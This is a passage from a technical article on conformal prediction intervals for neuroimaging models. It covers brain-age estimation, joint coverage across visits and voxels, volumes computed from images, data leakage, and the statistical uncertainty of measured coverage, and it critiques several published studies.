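The last three columns are the three scores. A negative distance means that the person's age is inside the raw limits, by that many years from the nearer limit. The raw limits contain only six of the nine ages. With nine people and a 90% target, q̂ is the largest score in each column, so the corrections are 9 years, 2.0 spreads and 1.3 years. Applied to three new people with a predicted age of 68, they give these intervals:

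| New person | Predicted spread | Raw limits | From absolute error | From error ÷ spread | From distance outside raw limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2 | 65 to 71 | 59 to 77 | 64 to 72 | 63.7 to 72.3 |
| K | 3.5 | 62 to 74 | 59 to 77 | 61 to 75 | 60.7 to 75.3 |
| L | 5 | 60 to 77 | 59 to 77 | 58 to 78 | 58.7 to 78.3 |

Using the absolute error as the score gives everyone an interval 18 years wide. J gets a margin of 9 years because of person I, even though no one in the calibration set with a spread of 2 had an error above 4 years. With a large calibration set of the same mix and bell-shaped errors, the margin would be about 6.1 years. Overall coverage would still be 90%, but the intervals would cover nearly everyone with a spread of 2 and only 78% of people with a spread of 5.

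#### Dividing by the predicted spread

Dividing each error by the predicted spread makes errors on easy and difficult scans comparable. The interval is then the prediction ± q̂ times the new person's predicted spread, so J gets 8 years and L gets 20.

Its weakness is the estimate of the spread. A common approach fits one model to the ages and another to the size of the first model's errors on the training people. Romano and colleagues point out that these errors are too small because the first model was fitted to minimize them. If a neural network reproduces the training ages almost perfectly, its training errors are all close to zero and give little information about which scans are difficult. Calibration still restores 90% coverage, but q̂ is large and the interval widths match the real difficulty poorly.

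A predicted spread near zero can also make a score very large. If a calibration person has an error of 4 years and a predicted spread of 0.2, the score is 20, and a few such people can inflate q̂ for everyone. A standard remedy is to add a constant to every spread. Adding 1 lowers this score to 4/1.2 = 3.3. Romano and colleagues found that adding a constant improved performance considerably. When the true spread is the same for everyone, though, dividing by an estimate of it only adds noise and makes the intervals wider than those from the plain absolute error.

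#### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano and colleagues proposed the score in the last column. For raw limits L and U and an actual age y, it is

s = max(L − y, y − U).

The interval for a new person is L − q̂ to U + q̂. With a correction of 1.3, K's raw limits of 62 to 74 become 60.7 to 75.3.

Because the score is negative for people inside their limits, q̂ can be negative too. This happens when more than about 90% of the calibration people fall strictly inside their raw limits. A correction of −0.8 would narrow K's interval to 62.8 to 73.2. If the score were zero for everyone inside the limits, the procedure could widen intervals but never narrow them. In rare cases a negative correction produces an empty interval, which counts as a miss. For example, a correction of −2 would change raw limits of 68 to 71 into 70 to 69.

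The correction changes the width of everyone's interval by the same number of years, whether the raw interval was 6 years wide or 17. All the differences in width between people therefore come from the base model. If the base model gives narrow intervals to the wrong people, the correction makes the average coverage right but doesn't change who gets the narrow intervals.

Using one correction for both limits also allows most misses to fall on one side, as they did in the raw intervals of Palma and colleagues. Romano and colleagues describe a version that calibrates each limit separately. For a 90% interval, it guarantees that at most 5% of people fall outside the interval on each side. Because each limit has its own α of 0.05, this version needs at least 19 calibration people instead of 9. It also made the intervals about 11 to 13% wider in their experiments.

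### How much narrower the intervals become

Romano and colleagues compared the three scores on 11 standard data sets, with targets such as medical spending, bicycle hire and concrete strength. They split each data set at random 20 times and divided the non-test data equally between training and calibration. Interval widths are in units of the target's average absolute value.

With neural networks, the average width of 90% intervals was 2.16 for the absolute error, 1.81 for the error divided by the spread and 1.40 for conformalized quantile regression. With random forests, the widths were almost the same, at 2.24, 1.82 and 1.41. Average coverage was between 89.9% and 90.3% for all six combinations of model and score, so the widths can be compared fairly. Conformalized quantile regression beat the other two scores on 10 of the 11 data sets.

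The raw quantile network, trained on all the non-test data, covered only 88.5% and still had slightly wider intervals (1.49). The raw quantile forest covered too much (92.6%), with a width of 2.23. The forest's improvement after calibration came partly from the negative corrections and partly from tuning, because Romano and colleagues chose the calibrated forest's raw quantile levels by cross-validation but fixed the uncalibrated forest's levels at 0.05 and 0.95. This tuning uses only the training set, so it doesn't affect the guarantee.

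*A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) compares the method of Romano and colleagues with another combination of quantile regression and conformal prediction, by Kivaranovic and colleagues. The method of Romano and colleagues typically gave narrower intervals. Under some extra assumptions, both methods are asymptotically efficient.

None of the 11 data sets contains brain scans, so brain-age studies may not see a reduction of a third. The gain depends on how much the uncertainty varies from scan to scan and how well the base model can predict that variation.

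### Sparing the data with cross-validation

Splitting a small sample leaves few people for training and calibration. If Palma and colleagues had kept half of their 229 volunteers for calibration, they would have had about 115 left to train on. Barber and colleagues explain that a small training set gives a poor model and wide intervals, while a small calibration set makes the width depend heavily on who happens to be in that set.

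The jackknife avoids the split. In a study of 200 people, the researcher leaves out each person in turn, fits a model to the other 199 and records its error on the person left out. This gives 200 errors, each from a model trained on nearly all the data. The researcher then fits a final model to all 200 people and uses the k-th smallest error as the margin around its predictions.

This ordinary jackknife does not guarantee coverage. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains that the final model has trained on one more person than the models that produced the 200 errors, so the new person's error is not quite comparable with them. One person usually makes little difference, but Barber and colleagues constructed an artificial example in which the jackknife's coverage is zero. They also found extremely poor coverage in simulations of a more realistic case,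 ordinary least squares with about as many features as people, which can easily happen with brain scans. Removing one person can then change the predictions a lot.

#### Jackknife+ and CV+

The jackknife+ of Barber and colleagues also uses the leave-one-out models to predict the newcomer's age. Suppose the model trained without person 1 was wrong about person 1 by 4 years and predicts 69 for the newcomer. Person 1 then contributes a lower value of 69 − 4 = 65 and an upper value of 69 + 4 = 73. Each of the other people contributes a pair in the same way. The lower limit is the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of the lower values, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the upper limit is the k-th smallest of the upper values. With 19 people and a 90% target, the limits are the second-lowest lower value and the second-highest upper value.

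For a nominal level of 1 − α, the jackknife+ guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, so a 90% interval is guaranteed only 80% coverage. An example with 19 study participants and one newcomer helps show why. For each pair among these 20 people, we could train a model on the other 18 and see which of the two has the larger prediction error. The jackknife+ interval can miss the newcomer's true value only if the newcomer has the larger error in at least 18 of their 19 comparisons.

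In split conformal prediction, one model scores everyone and so ranks them in a single order, in which only two of the 20 people can have larger errors than 18 others. With a different model for each pair, the comparisons can be circular: A does worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Three people can then each do worse than 18 others. The newcomer has up to a 3 in 20 chance of being one of them, so coverage could be as low as 85%. In large samples the share of such people can approach 20%. Barber and colleagues construct cases where coverage does fall to nearly 1 − 2α, so the low bound is not just a weakness of the proof.

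CV+ applies the same idea to groups of people. With ten groups (folds), the researcher trains ten models, each without one fold, and uses each model to calculate the errors in the missing fold and to make a prediction for the newcomer. With n people and K folds, the guaranteed coverage is lower than in the jackknife+ by the smaller of 2(1 − 1/K)/(n/K + 1) and (1 − K/n)/(K + 1). For 200 people and ten folds, the difference is 8.6 percentage points, so a 90% interval has a guaranteed coverage of at least 71%. With 10,000 people, the difference is 0.2 points.

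The table below applies the comparison by Barber and colleagues to 200 people at a nominal level of 90%. The jackknife-minmax subtracts the jackknife's margin from the lowest leave-one-out prediction and adds it to the highest. Full conformal prediction adds the new person to the training data with a trial age, refits the model, and keeps that age if the new person's error is not unusually large.

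| Method | Models to train | Guaranteed coverage | Typical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 90% | about 90% |
| Jackknife | 201 | none | about 90%, less if the model is unstable |
| Jackknife+ | 200 | 80% | about 90% |
| CV+ with ten folds | 10 | 71% | 90% or slightly more |
| Jackknife-minmax | 200 | 90% | more than 90% |
| Full conformal | one for each new person and trial age | 90% | about 90%, more if the model overfits |

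In practice the jackknife+ usually reaches its nominal level, and Barber and colleagues recommend it over the ordinary jackknife. A researcher who needs guaranteed coverage of 90% can run it with α = 0.05, which makes the intervals wider.

Training 200 neural networks on whole-brain images is rarely practical, but some models have shortcuts. Linear regression can give all the leave-one-out errors from a single fit. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a random sample of the participants, so the trees whose samples left out a particular person form a forest trained without that person. For large networks, the realistic options are CV+ with a few folds or a plain split.

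### A brain-age network calibrated on 1,000 people

Ernsting and colleagues had enough data to hold out 1,000 people from the German National Cohort for calibration. They retrained their group's earlier 101-quantile network on the rest of the cohort and corrected its quantiles with the score from conformalized quantile regression. For the 90% interval, they subtracted the 901st smallest of the 1,000 scores from the raw 5% quantile and added it to the raw 95% quantile. They calibrated the other quantiles the same way, with a separate correction for each level.

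They expected a calibration set of this size to prevent the quantiles from crossing, but correcting each quantile separately can still make them cross. Suppose someone's raw 5% and 6% quantiles are 62.0 and 62.1 years, and the corrections lower them by 0.3 and 0.5 years. The corrected quantiles are 61.7 and 61.6 years, so the 5% quantile is now above the 6% quantile. The guarantee limits the average coverage at each level but doesn't keep the quantiles in order.

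Ernsting and colleagues tested the network on four outside data sets:

- BiDirect has 1,460 people from Münster, including patients with depression or heart disease.
- The Marburg-Münster Affective Disorders Cohort has 1,877 people, about half of them with depression or bipolar disorder.
- IXI has 561 healthy people scanned at three London hospitals.
- ADNI has 2,205 people, of whom 1,406 have mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease.

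Accuracy was similar to or better than the earlier network's. The typical error in cross-validation on the German cohort was 2.92 years, compared with 2.95 for the earlier network. It fell from 3.91 to 3.69 years among the healthy participants of the Marburg-Münster cohort and from 4.57 to 4.40 in IXI. In BiDirect, it fell from 3.45 to 3.02 according to the results table, although the paper's text gives 3.24.

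The conformal correction probably did not cause these improvements. Ernsting and colleagues used the mean of the corrected quantiles as the predicted age, and the correction lowers one quantile of each pair by as much as it raises the other, so their mean stays the same. The improvements could instead come from retraining the network, or from using a mean where the earlier network used a median.

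#### Does the guarantee hold for every participant?

The theorem guarantees only marginal coverage, so Ernsting and colleagues go beyond it when they claim that their tests confirm the guarantees for every participant. The University of Münster group likewise says on its project page that the guarantees make it possible to evaluate an individual's brain age.

Testing can't measure coverage for each person, because each participant has only one actual age, which is either inside the interval or outside it. The widths of the intervals differ between participants, but the network produces those differences, and the theorem doesn't show that they are right.

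A separate problem is that participants in the outside data sets are not exchangeable with those in the calibration set. All scans in the German cohort came from identical Siemens scanners. BiDirect used a Philips scanner, and the Marburg-Münster cohort used two other Siemens models. IXI used two Philips scanners and one from General Electric, and two of these three had half the magnetic field strength. Participants' average age is 52 in the German cohort but 36 in the Marburg-Münster cohort, and three of the four outside data sets include many patients.

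The typical error in IXI was 4.40 years, about 1.5 times the error in the German cohort. If the errors were normally distributed and the widths stayed the same, intervals with 90% coverage in the German cohort would cover only about 73% of people in IXI. The network's intervals can widen for unfamiliar scans, so actual coverage may have been higher, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Ernsting and colleagues measured coverage, and they describe the corrected intervals as much more conservative than the raw ones. High coverage in an outside data set is useful evidence about that data set, but it doesn't confirm the theorem, which applies only to people who are exchangeable with the calibration set. Under the theorem, average coverage for those people is less than 0.1 percentage points above the nominal level, provided that no scores tie.

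Their coverage plot includes the German cohort and three of the outside data sets but omits ADNI, which has more than a third of the outside participants. The network had to extrapolate most in ADNI. The oldest person in the German cohort was 72, while the average age in ADNI was 73 and the oldest participant was 91. If ages in ADNI roughly follow a bell curve, more than half of its participants were older than anyone in the training or calibration data. Ernsting and colleagues nevertheless used the calibrated quantiles to compare patients with healthy volunteers in ADNI.

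The coverage guarantee holds on average over new participants drawn at random from the German cohort. The same guarantee for patients at a London hospital would require calibration data from that hospital, or a weighted version of the procedure that adjusts for known differences between the two groups.

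## Intervals for several values at once: later visits, several biomarkers, image voxels

Split conformal prediction gives the right average coverage when a model predicts one number per person. Many models of the brain predict several, such as the volume of the hippocampus at each of five yearly visits. If each of the five volumes has a 90% interval and the misses are independent, the probability that all five intervals contain the true volumes is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

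Joint coverage is the probability that all of a person's intervals contain their true values at once. For five 90% intervals, it can range from 50%, if no two ever miss for the same person, to 90%, if they always miss together. Calibrating each interval separately doesn't show where in this range joint coverage lies.

A doctor who only wants to know about the two-year visit doesn't need joint coverage and can use that visit's interval on its own. But if a clinic investigates everyone whose volume falls outside its 90% interval at any of five visits, and falling outside at one visit is independent of the others, it would investigate 41% of patients even if all of them were developing as the model expects.

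### Splitting the error among the intervals

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error equally among the intervals. To get 90% joint coverage from five intervals, the researcher gives each one a fifth of the 10% allowed error, so α = 0.02 and each is a 98% interval. This works because of the union bound, which states that the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of missing. As the survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) notes, the correction needs no assumption about how the errors depend on each other.

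The Bonferroni correction makes the intervals wider. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the prediction and a 98% interval extends 2.33, which makes it 41% wider. If the five errors are independent, little of this extra width is wasted, because joint coverage is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. A variant called the Šidák correction, which *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025) tries alongside Bonferroni, assumes independence and raises each α only from 0.0200 to 0.0209. But if the five errors always rise and fall together, the 98% intervals have joint coverage of 98%, and ordinary 90% intervals would have been enough.

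Errors at successive visits are usually correlated. If a person's hippocampus is smaller than predicted at the second year, it will probably still be smaller than predicted at the third. *Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) warns that the correction over-covers most when errors are correlated like this. In the experiments of *Joint Prediction Regions for time-series models* (2024), corrected intervals with a 90% target had joint coverage of 89% for forecasts of 6 time steps, 93% for 12, 97% for 18 and 100% for 24.

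Splitting the error also requires more people in the calibration set. A 98% conformal interval needs at least 49, compared with 9 for a 90% interval. For 26 biomarkers and a 90% joint target, the minimum is 259.

### Calibrating the largest error

The alternative is to give each person a single score that covers all their outputs. The researcher divides each error by the model's predicted spread for that output and keeps the largest result. Suppose a calibration person has three visits, with errors of 60, 150 and 200 mm³ and predicted spreads of 100, 150 and 250 mm³. The scaled errors are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.8, so their score is 1.0. The researcher then calculates the correction q̂ from the calibration scores, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. If q̂ is 2.1, a new person with the same three spreads gets margins of 210, 315 and 525 mm³.

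All of the new person's values are inside their intervals exactly when the largest scaled error is at most q̂. The usual ranking argument therefore gives a coverage guarantee for all the intervals together. Nine calibration people are enough for a 90% target, however many outputs there are.

A margin based on the largest error shrinks as the errors become more correlated. For five normally distributed errors, the margin needed for 90% joint coverage is 2.31 standard deviations if they are independent, about 2.08 if every pair has a correlation of 0.8, and 1.645 if they are identical. The union bound gives 2.33 in all three cases. *Conformal prediction regions for dependent censored lifetimes* (2026) derives the same pattern for survival times, where the gain disappears under independence and grows with dependence. It also notes that, without further assumptions, neither method's region is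 guaranteed to lie inside the other's.

One reason is that the maximum score depends heavily on the scaling. Errors in ventricular volume can be thousands of cubic millimetres. Without scaling, these would determine q̂, and the hippocampus would get a margin about as large as the hippocampus itself. Predicted spreads near zero also inflate q̂. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by setting a minimum for each spread, equal to a quarter of the typical size of that biomarker's errors.

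Even with good scaling, more outputs mean wider intervals. Zhong and colleagues used one maximum score for 26 measures of Alzheimer's disease, including amyloid, tau and cognitive tests. The least predictable measure determined the width of all the intervals, which made the others too wide for clinical use. Their remedy is to choose the outputs that matter before calibrating, for example two cognitive scores.

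### Brain volumes at irregular visits

Tassopoulou and colleagues used a maximum score to forecast hippocampal and ventricular volume. Their 2,200 participants, from ADNI and the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging (BLSA), were 75 years old on average and were followed for an average of 65 months. About half were cognitively normal, 35% had mild cognitive impairment and 16% had Alzheimer's disease. The models used data from the first visit, including the volumes of 145 brain regions, sex and diagnosis, to predict hippocampal or ventricular volume any chosen number of months later.

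People in such studies miss appointments and come back at different times, whereas earlier versions of the maximum score required the same time points for everyone. Keeping only participants with scans at 3, 7, 9 and 12 months would have left 37 of the 2,200. Tassopoulou and colleagues instead take the maximum over whichever visits a person actually made:

R = max over visits t of |Yₜ − Ŷₜ| / σₜ,

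where Yₜ is the measured volume, Ŷₜ the prediction and σₜ the model's predicted standard deviation for that time. Their theorem states that, with q̂ set by the usual conformal rule, the band Ŷₜ ± q̂σₜ contains the new person's volumes at all their visits with a probability of at least 1 − α. With their 414 calibration people and a 90% target, q̂ is the 374th smallest score.

The proof treats each person's data, including the visit dates, as one exchangeable unit. Coverage is therefore an average over people with different schedules, and people with more visits have more chances to fall outside the band. If the band covers each visit with 95% probability, independently of the others, it covers all the visits for 95% of people who come once but only 60% of those who come ten times. A clinic that scanned its patients much more often than ADNI and BLSA did could not rely on the guarantee, even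 if the patients were otherwise the same.

#### Results for five models

Before calibration, the bands from the two Gaussian process models of Tassopoulou and colleagues covered too many people, while those from quantile regression, dropout and the bootstrap ensemble covered too few. One of the Gaussian process models, a deep-kernel Gaussian process, works on features extracted by a neural network. The other, a deep mixed-effects model, adds a Gaussian process to a trend learned by a network. Calibration narrowed the bands of these two models and widened those of the other three, which brought the coverage of all five close to 90%.

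All the bands tended to widen with time since the first visit. The paper plots coverage and width without listing the values, and the widths are in standardized units, so it does not give a typical margin in cubic millimetres.

Calibration narrowed the Gaussian process bands, which is more interesting than the 90% coverage that the theorem predicts for random splits of one data set. The bands narrowed even though the calibrated models had less training data. The raw models trained on everyone outside the test set, while the calibrated models trained on four fifths of those people and used the rest for calibration.

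#### A risk score from the pessimistic end of the band

The same study used the bands to look for people with mild cognitive impairment who would later develop Alzheimer's disease. The usual score is the predicted rate of change in hippocampal volume. If the volume is 3,500 mm³ at the first visit and the prediction for 24 months later is 3,300 mm³, the rate is −8.3 mm³ a month. The new score, the rate-of-change bound, replaces the predicted volume with the lower limit of the band. If that limit is 3,100 mm³, the bound is −16.7 mm³ a month.

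This analysis included 720 people, of whom 258 progressed to Alzheimer's disease and 462 did not. Each score had its own threshold, chosen to maximize the share of progressors flagged minus the share of stable people flagged. With the calibrated dropout model, the predicted rate flagged 74.0% of progressors (about 191 people) and the bound flagged 91.5% (about 236). Tassopoulou and colleagues describe this in their abstract as identifying 17.5% more high-risk people, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. The number of progressors flagged rose by 24%.

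The paper doesn't give the number of false alarms, but it can be calculated from the precision, the share of flagged people who progressed. Precision fell from 43.2% to 39.5%.

| Calibrated dropout model | Predicted rate | Rate-of-change bound |
|---|---|---|
| Progressors flagged, of 258 | 191 | 236 |
| Stable people flagged, of 462 | about 250 | about 360 |
| Total flagged, of 720 | about 440 | about 600 |
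| Area under the curve | 0.608 | 0.526 |

Flagging the 45 additional progressors therefore produced about 110 additional false alarms. Flagging more people at random until 45 more progressors were included would have produced about 140, so using the bound to choose whom to add was only a little better than choosing at random.

With the bound, the area under the curve fell in all ten models that Tassopoulou and colleagues tested (five raw and five calibrated), and it was below 0.5 in six of them. This area is the probability that a score ranks a random progressor as being at higher risk than a random stable person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the raw deep-kernel Gaussian process, it fell from 0.716 to 0.435. Tassopoulou and colleagues argue that overall discrimination did not get worse, because the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of progressors found, stayed about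 the same (0.546 and 0.552). The area under the curve is more informative here, because flagging all 720 people would give an F1 score of 0.53.

This is probably because the bound divides the band's margin by the time to the person's last visit. A margin of 200 mm³ makes the rate steeper by 33 mm³ a month if the last visit is at 6 months, but by only 3.3 mm³ a month if it is at 60 months. People with a short follow-up therefore look high-risk regardless of how fast their brains are changing. Calculating the bound at the same time point for everyone, such as two years, would remove this effect.

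Tassopoulou and colleagues acknowledge the loss of precision and present the bound as a complement to the predicted rate, for screening in which missing a patient is worse than a false alarm. That is a reasonable use, but lowering the threshold on the predicted rate would also find more progressors, and might produce fewer false alarms because the predicted rate ranks patients better. On their project page, they say that the bound also reduces false positives among stable patients, which contradicts the precision figures in the paper.

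### Limits for every voxel

Some models return a whole image. For example, a network can reconstruct an MRI image from only some of the usual measurements, which makes the scan faster, but the network may invent or remove details. *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) puts an interval around the brightness of every pixel in the reconstruction. The network predicts the image and, using the pinball loss, a lower and an upper margin for each pixel. Calibration then multiplies all the margins by one factor, λ.

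To choose λ, they calculate the share of pixels outside the limits in each calibration image. The average of these shares, plus a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for n images, must be no more than α. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the calibration set then gives a λ for which new images have, on average, at least 1 − α of their pixels inside the limits. One of their experiments used 3,474 slices of knee scans for calibration, with α and δ both 0.1. The formula gives a safety margin of 1.8 percentage points, so λ must leave no more than 8.2% of calibration pixels outside the limits. In practice, they used a slightly tighter formula. The guarantee assumes independent images, but slices of the same knee are not independent.

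Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to brain scans in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, using 689 scans for calibration. The factor λ was 1.31 for scans made twice as fast as normal, 1.54 at four times and 1.87 at ten times. The raw limits were therefore too narrow at every speed, most of all for the fastest scans.

Interval width was also a good guide to where the reconstruction was wrong. At four times the normal speed and above, its correlation with the actual error was at least 0.90 after both maps were blurred. Without blurring, the correlation was 0.39, so width is better for finding unreliable regions than unreliable pixels. The paper's tables report these correlations and the average widths, but not coverage on the test scans.

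#### What an average over voxels leaves out

If a lesion takes up 1,000 of a scan's million voxels, the intervals could miss every voxel in the lesion and still cover 99.9% of the scan. Empty background also inflates average coverage. If 40% of the voxels are background that the intervals always cover, 90% coverage overall requires only 83% coverage in the head.

Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the intervals may fail systematically on the most difficult pixels. To check for this, they sort the pixels into four groups by interval width and compare the share of misses in each. Quantile regression had the most even shares among the methods they recommend, but the guarantee doesn't require even shares.

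A single λ is also crude because it widens every interval in the same proportion. The network of Ye and colleagues takes the quantile level as an input, so calibration adjusts that level instead, for example from 0.95 to 0.97 for the upper limit. This can move the limit a long way at one pixel and hardly at all at another. The intervals were narrower than those from a single λ at the same coverage, but coverage is still guaranteed only on average over all pixels and images.

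Joint coverage of every voxel isn't a realistic aim. For a million voxels and a 90% target, the union bound would require almost 10 million calibration scans. With a maximum score, the worst voxel in each scan would determine the interval width everywhere.

### Volumes computed from an image

Clinicians often want one number from the image, such as the volume of the hippocampus. The voxels' lower and upper limits alone are not enough to compute a valid interval for that number, because they contain no information about how the errors are correlated. Suppose the volume is a sum over 3,000 voxels of 1 mm³, and the estimated share of hippocampal tissue in each voxel has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding up the 90% limits gives a margin of 493 mm³, which is correct if the error is the same in every voxel. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the correct margin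 is 9 mm³.

The interval can also be too narrow or in the wrong place. Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction*, tested this on computed tomography (CT) scans of the chest, reconstructed from a small number of X-ray views. They compared calibrated pixel limits with calibrating the quantity itself, for a target of 90%:

| Quantity | Coverage from calibrated pixel limits | Coverage from calibrating the quantity |
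|---|---|---|
| Fat | 31.6% | 90.2% |
| Heart volume | 22.5% | 93.5% |
| Left lung volume | 2.5% | 93.5% |
| Right lung volume | 0.0% | 93.0% |

For fat, the pixel limits gave intervals three times as wide as direct calibration and still missed two thirds of the true values. A pixel counts as fat if its brightness is within a certain range, so making the whole image brighter can add fat in one place and remove it in another. For the right lung, the average width was almost zero. Lungs look dark on CT, so the image made from the upper limits probably shows a smaller lung than the image made from the lower limits, which would reverse the ends of the interval. The heart and lung results come from only 40 patients, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

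Direct calibration is ordinary split conformal prediction. For each calibration person, the researcher computes the volume from the model's image and from the reference image, and uses the difference as the score. This works however the voxels' errors are correlated, because the score includes their combined effect. Other studies calibrate the final measurement in the same way, including *COMPASS* (2025) for areas in medical images, *CUTE-MRI* (2025) for measurements from accelerated scans, and *ConRad* (2026) for features computed from the outline of a structure.

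Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient Conformal Volumetry for Template-Based Segmentation*, did this for 409 brain MRI scans. Their software warps a labelled template brain to fit each person's scan and measures the volumes of the warped labels. With one of two warping programs, 90% intervals for total volume were 159 mL wide using the absolute error and 130 mL using conformalized quantile regression. Their own method uses details of the warping to predict the ratio of true to measured volume, and calibrates the error in that ratio. Its intervals were 105 mL wide. Coverage was 90% or 91% for all three methods.

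They also made intervals for 35 brain structures, calibrating each one on its own. Even if every interval has exactly 90% coverage, people will have an average of 3.5 structures outside their limits. If the misses were independent, only 2.5% of people would have none. A clinician who reads all 35 intervals therefore needs joint calibration, or should expect a few misses in almost everyone.

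## Checking coverage and width on held-out people

The conformal guarantee does not apply to raw quantile limits, and it gives no information about width. A check on a test set measures both coverage and width, and can also expose programming mistakes:

1. Group the scans by person and the people by family. Assign whole families at random to the training, calibration or test set.
2. Fit every step that learns from data on the training set alone. This includes harmonization (a statistical adjustment that removes differences between scanners or sites), feature selection, tuning and the base model.
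3. Fix the nonconformity score and the nominal levels.
4. Use the calibration set once, to compute the correction.
5. Use the test set once, to measure coverage, the misses on each side and the width.

If a researcher changes the model because of a disappointing test result, the test set has become part of the tuning, and the revised model needs to be checked on new people.

Small studies can follow the same rule with cross-validation. In each of ten rounds, Palma and colleagues held out a tenth of the volunteers and used only the others to recompute the main patterns of brain difference and refit the quantile model.

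### How leakage shows in the results

Leakage means that information about held-out people reaches the model during training. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced leakage into models that predict age, attention problems and reasoning scores from the connections between brain regions (*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*). In one data set of about 500 young people, models trained without leakage could not predict attention problems (the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.01). Using everyone's data, including the test people's, to select the connections raised the correlation to 0.48.

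They measured accuracy, not intervals, but we can estimate the effect on intervals from their figures. With the leak, the typical error was 0.88 standard deviations of the scores. Without it, the typical error was 1.06 standard deviations, which is worse than predicting the mean for everyone. If the errors are normally distributed, 90% intervals calibrated on the leaky errors would cover only about 83% of new people. Coverage on the test set would still be 90%, because the leak shrinks the errors of calibration and test people equally.

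Other mistakes affect only one of the two sets, and these do change the measured coverage:

| Mistake | Coverage on the test set | Coverage for new people |
|---|---|---|
| Some people in both training and calibration sets | too low | too low |
| Some people in both training and test sets | too high | as intended |
| Some people in both calibration and test sets | pulled towards the nominal level | as intended on average, but the test can hide an unlucky calibration set |
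| Repeat scans scattered at random over all three sets | as intended | too low |
| Features selected using everyone's true values | as intended | too low |
| Score or settings chosen on the calibration set | slightly too low | slightly too low |
| Score or settings chosen on the test set | flattering | usually lower than measured |

The fourth and fifth mistakes are the most dangerous because the coverage looks right, and the only sign of a problem on the test set is that the intervals are surprisingly narrow.

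Some kinds of data leakage affect measured performance more than others. When Rosenblatt and colleagues duplicated 20% of the participants, the correlation rose by 0.28 for attention problems, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.04 for age. Splitting families between training and test sets raised it by at most 0.02 in data where most participants had no relatives, but by 0.04 for age among 563 pairs of twins. Correcting for site on all the data at once made almost no difference, but Rosenblatt and colleagues warn that it could matter a lot if the patients came from one site and the healthy volunteers from another.

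Leakage can also make a model look worse. Removing the effects of other variables from all the data at once, instead of within the training set, lowered the correlation by up to 0.09. That would make calibrated intervals wider than necessary.

Leakage affected predictions of age less than those of the other two targets, probably because the scans contain a strong signal for age. Intervals for cognitive scores warrant more suspicion, as do intervals from small samples, where the effects of leakage varied much more.

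### Measured coverage is an estimate

If the true coverage is p and the test set has m independent people, the measured coverage has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). With 229 people and a true coverage of 90%, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points. Palma and colleagues measured 86%, which is two standard errors below 90%. If the true coverage were 90%, a result this low or lower would occur about 3% of the time. The measurement is compatible with any true coverage from about 81% to 90%. These figures are approximate because the ten cross-validation models share most of their training data.

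Estimating the coverage of a 90% interval with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 held-out people. With 50 people, the standard error is 4.2 points, so a measured coverage of 84% would be weak evidence that the true coverage is below 90%. The sample size is the number of people, because ten scans of one person don't give ten independent results, and neither do the million voxels of one image.

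### Luck in the calibration set

Even an unlimited test set would rarely show exactly 90%, because the correction depends on who happens to be in the calibration set.

If the calibration people are independent draws from the population and no scores tie, the true coverage follows an exact Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution across calibration samples, whatever the model or the target. Here n is the number of calibration scores and k is the rank that the conformal procedure uses. The result holds because the scores' percentiles in the population are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the true coverage is the k-th smallest of them.

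For 90% intervals, the standard deviation of the true coverage across calibration sets is about 0.03 with 100 calibration people and 0.009 with 1,000. With the minimum of nine people, the true coverage is distributed like the largest of nine random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It is below 80% when all nine are below 0.8, which has a probability of 0.8⁹, or 13%. With 100 people, the probability of a true coverage below 85% is 5.5%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean coverage across calibration sets, not the chance of drawing a set that gives low coverage.

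*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives the number of calibration people needed for a chosen precision. A 90% interval needs 90 people for its true coverage to be within 5 percentage points of nominal with 90% probability. Getting within 1 point with the same probability requires 2,429 people, and getting within half a point requires 9,733.

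The measured coverage contains both the luck of the calibration set and the sampling error of the test set. Its standard deviation, in percentage points for a 90% interval, follows from a formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give:

| | 100 test people | 1,000 test people | Unlimited test people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 calibration people | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 calibration people | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

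Whether to count both sources of error or only the test error depends on the question. Suppose a researcher calibrates 90% intervals on 100 people and measures 86% coverage on 229 others. The combined standard deviation is 3.6 points, so a shortfall of 4 points is no reason to suspect the code. But a clinic that adopts these intervals also adopts their calibration set, so it needs to know the coverage given that set. Only the test error of 2.0 points matters then, and 86% is fairly good evidence that the intervals cover too few people, even if the code is correct.

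A researcher who wants to guard against an unlucky calibration sample can use a higher rank. With 100 calibration people, the usual 90% correction is the 91st smallest score. Using the 96th smallest instead gives a probability of about 98% that true coverage is at least 90%. This makes the intervals wider and raises average coverage to 95%.

### Why 100 splits are not 100 tests

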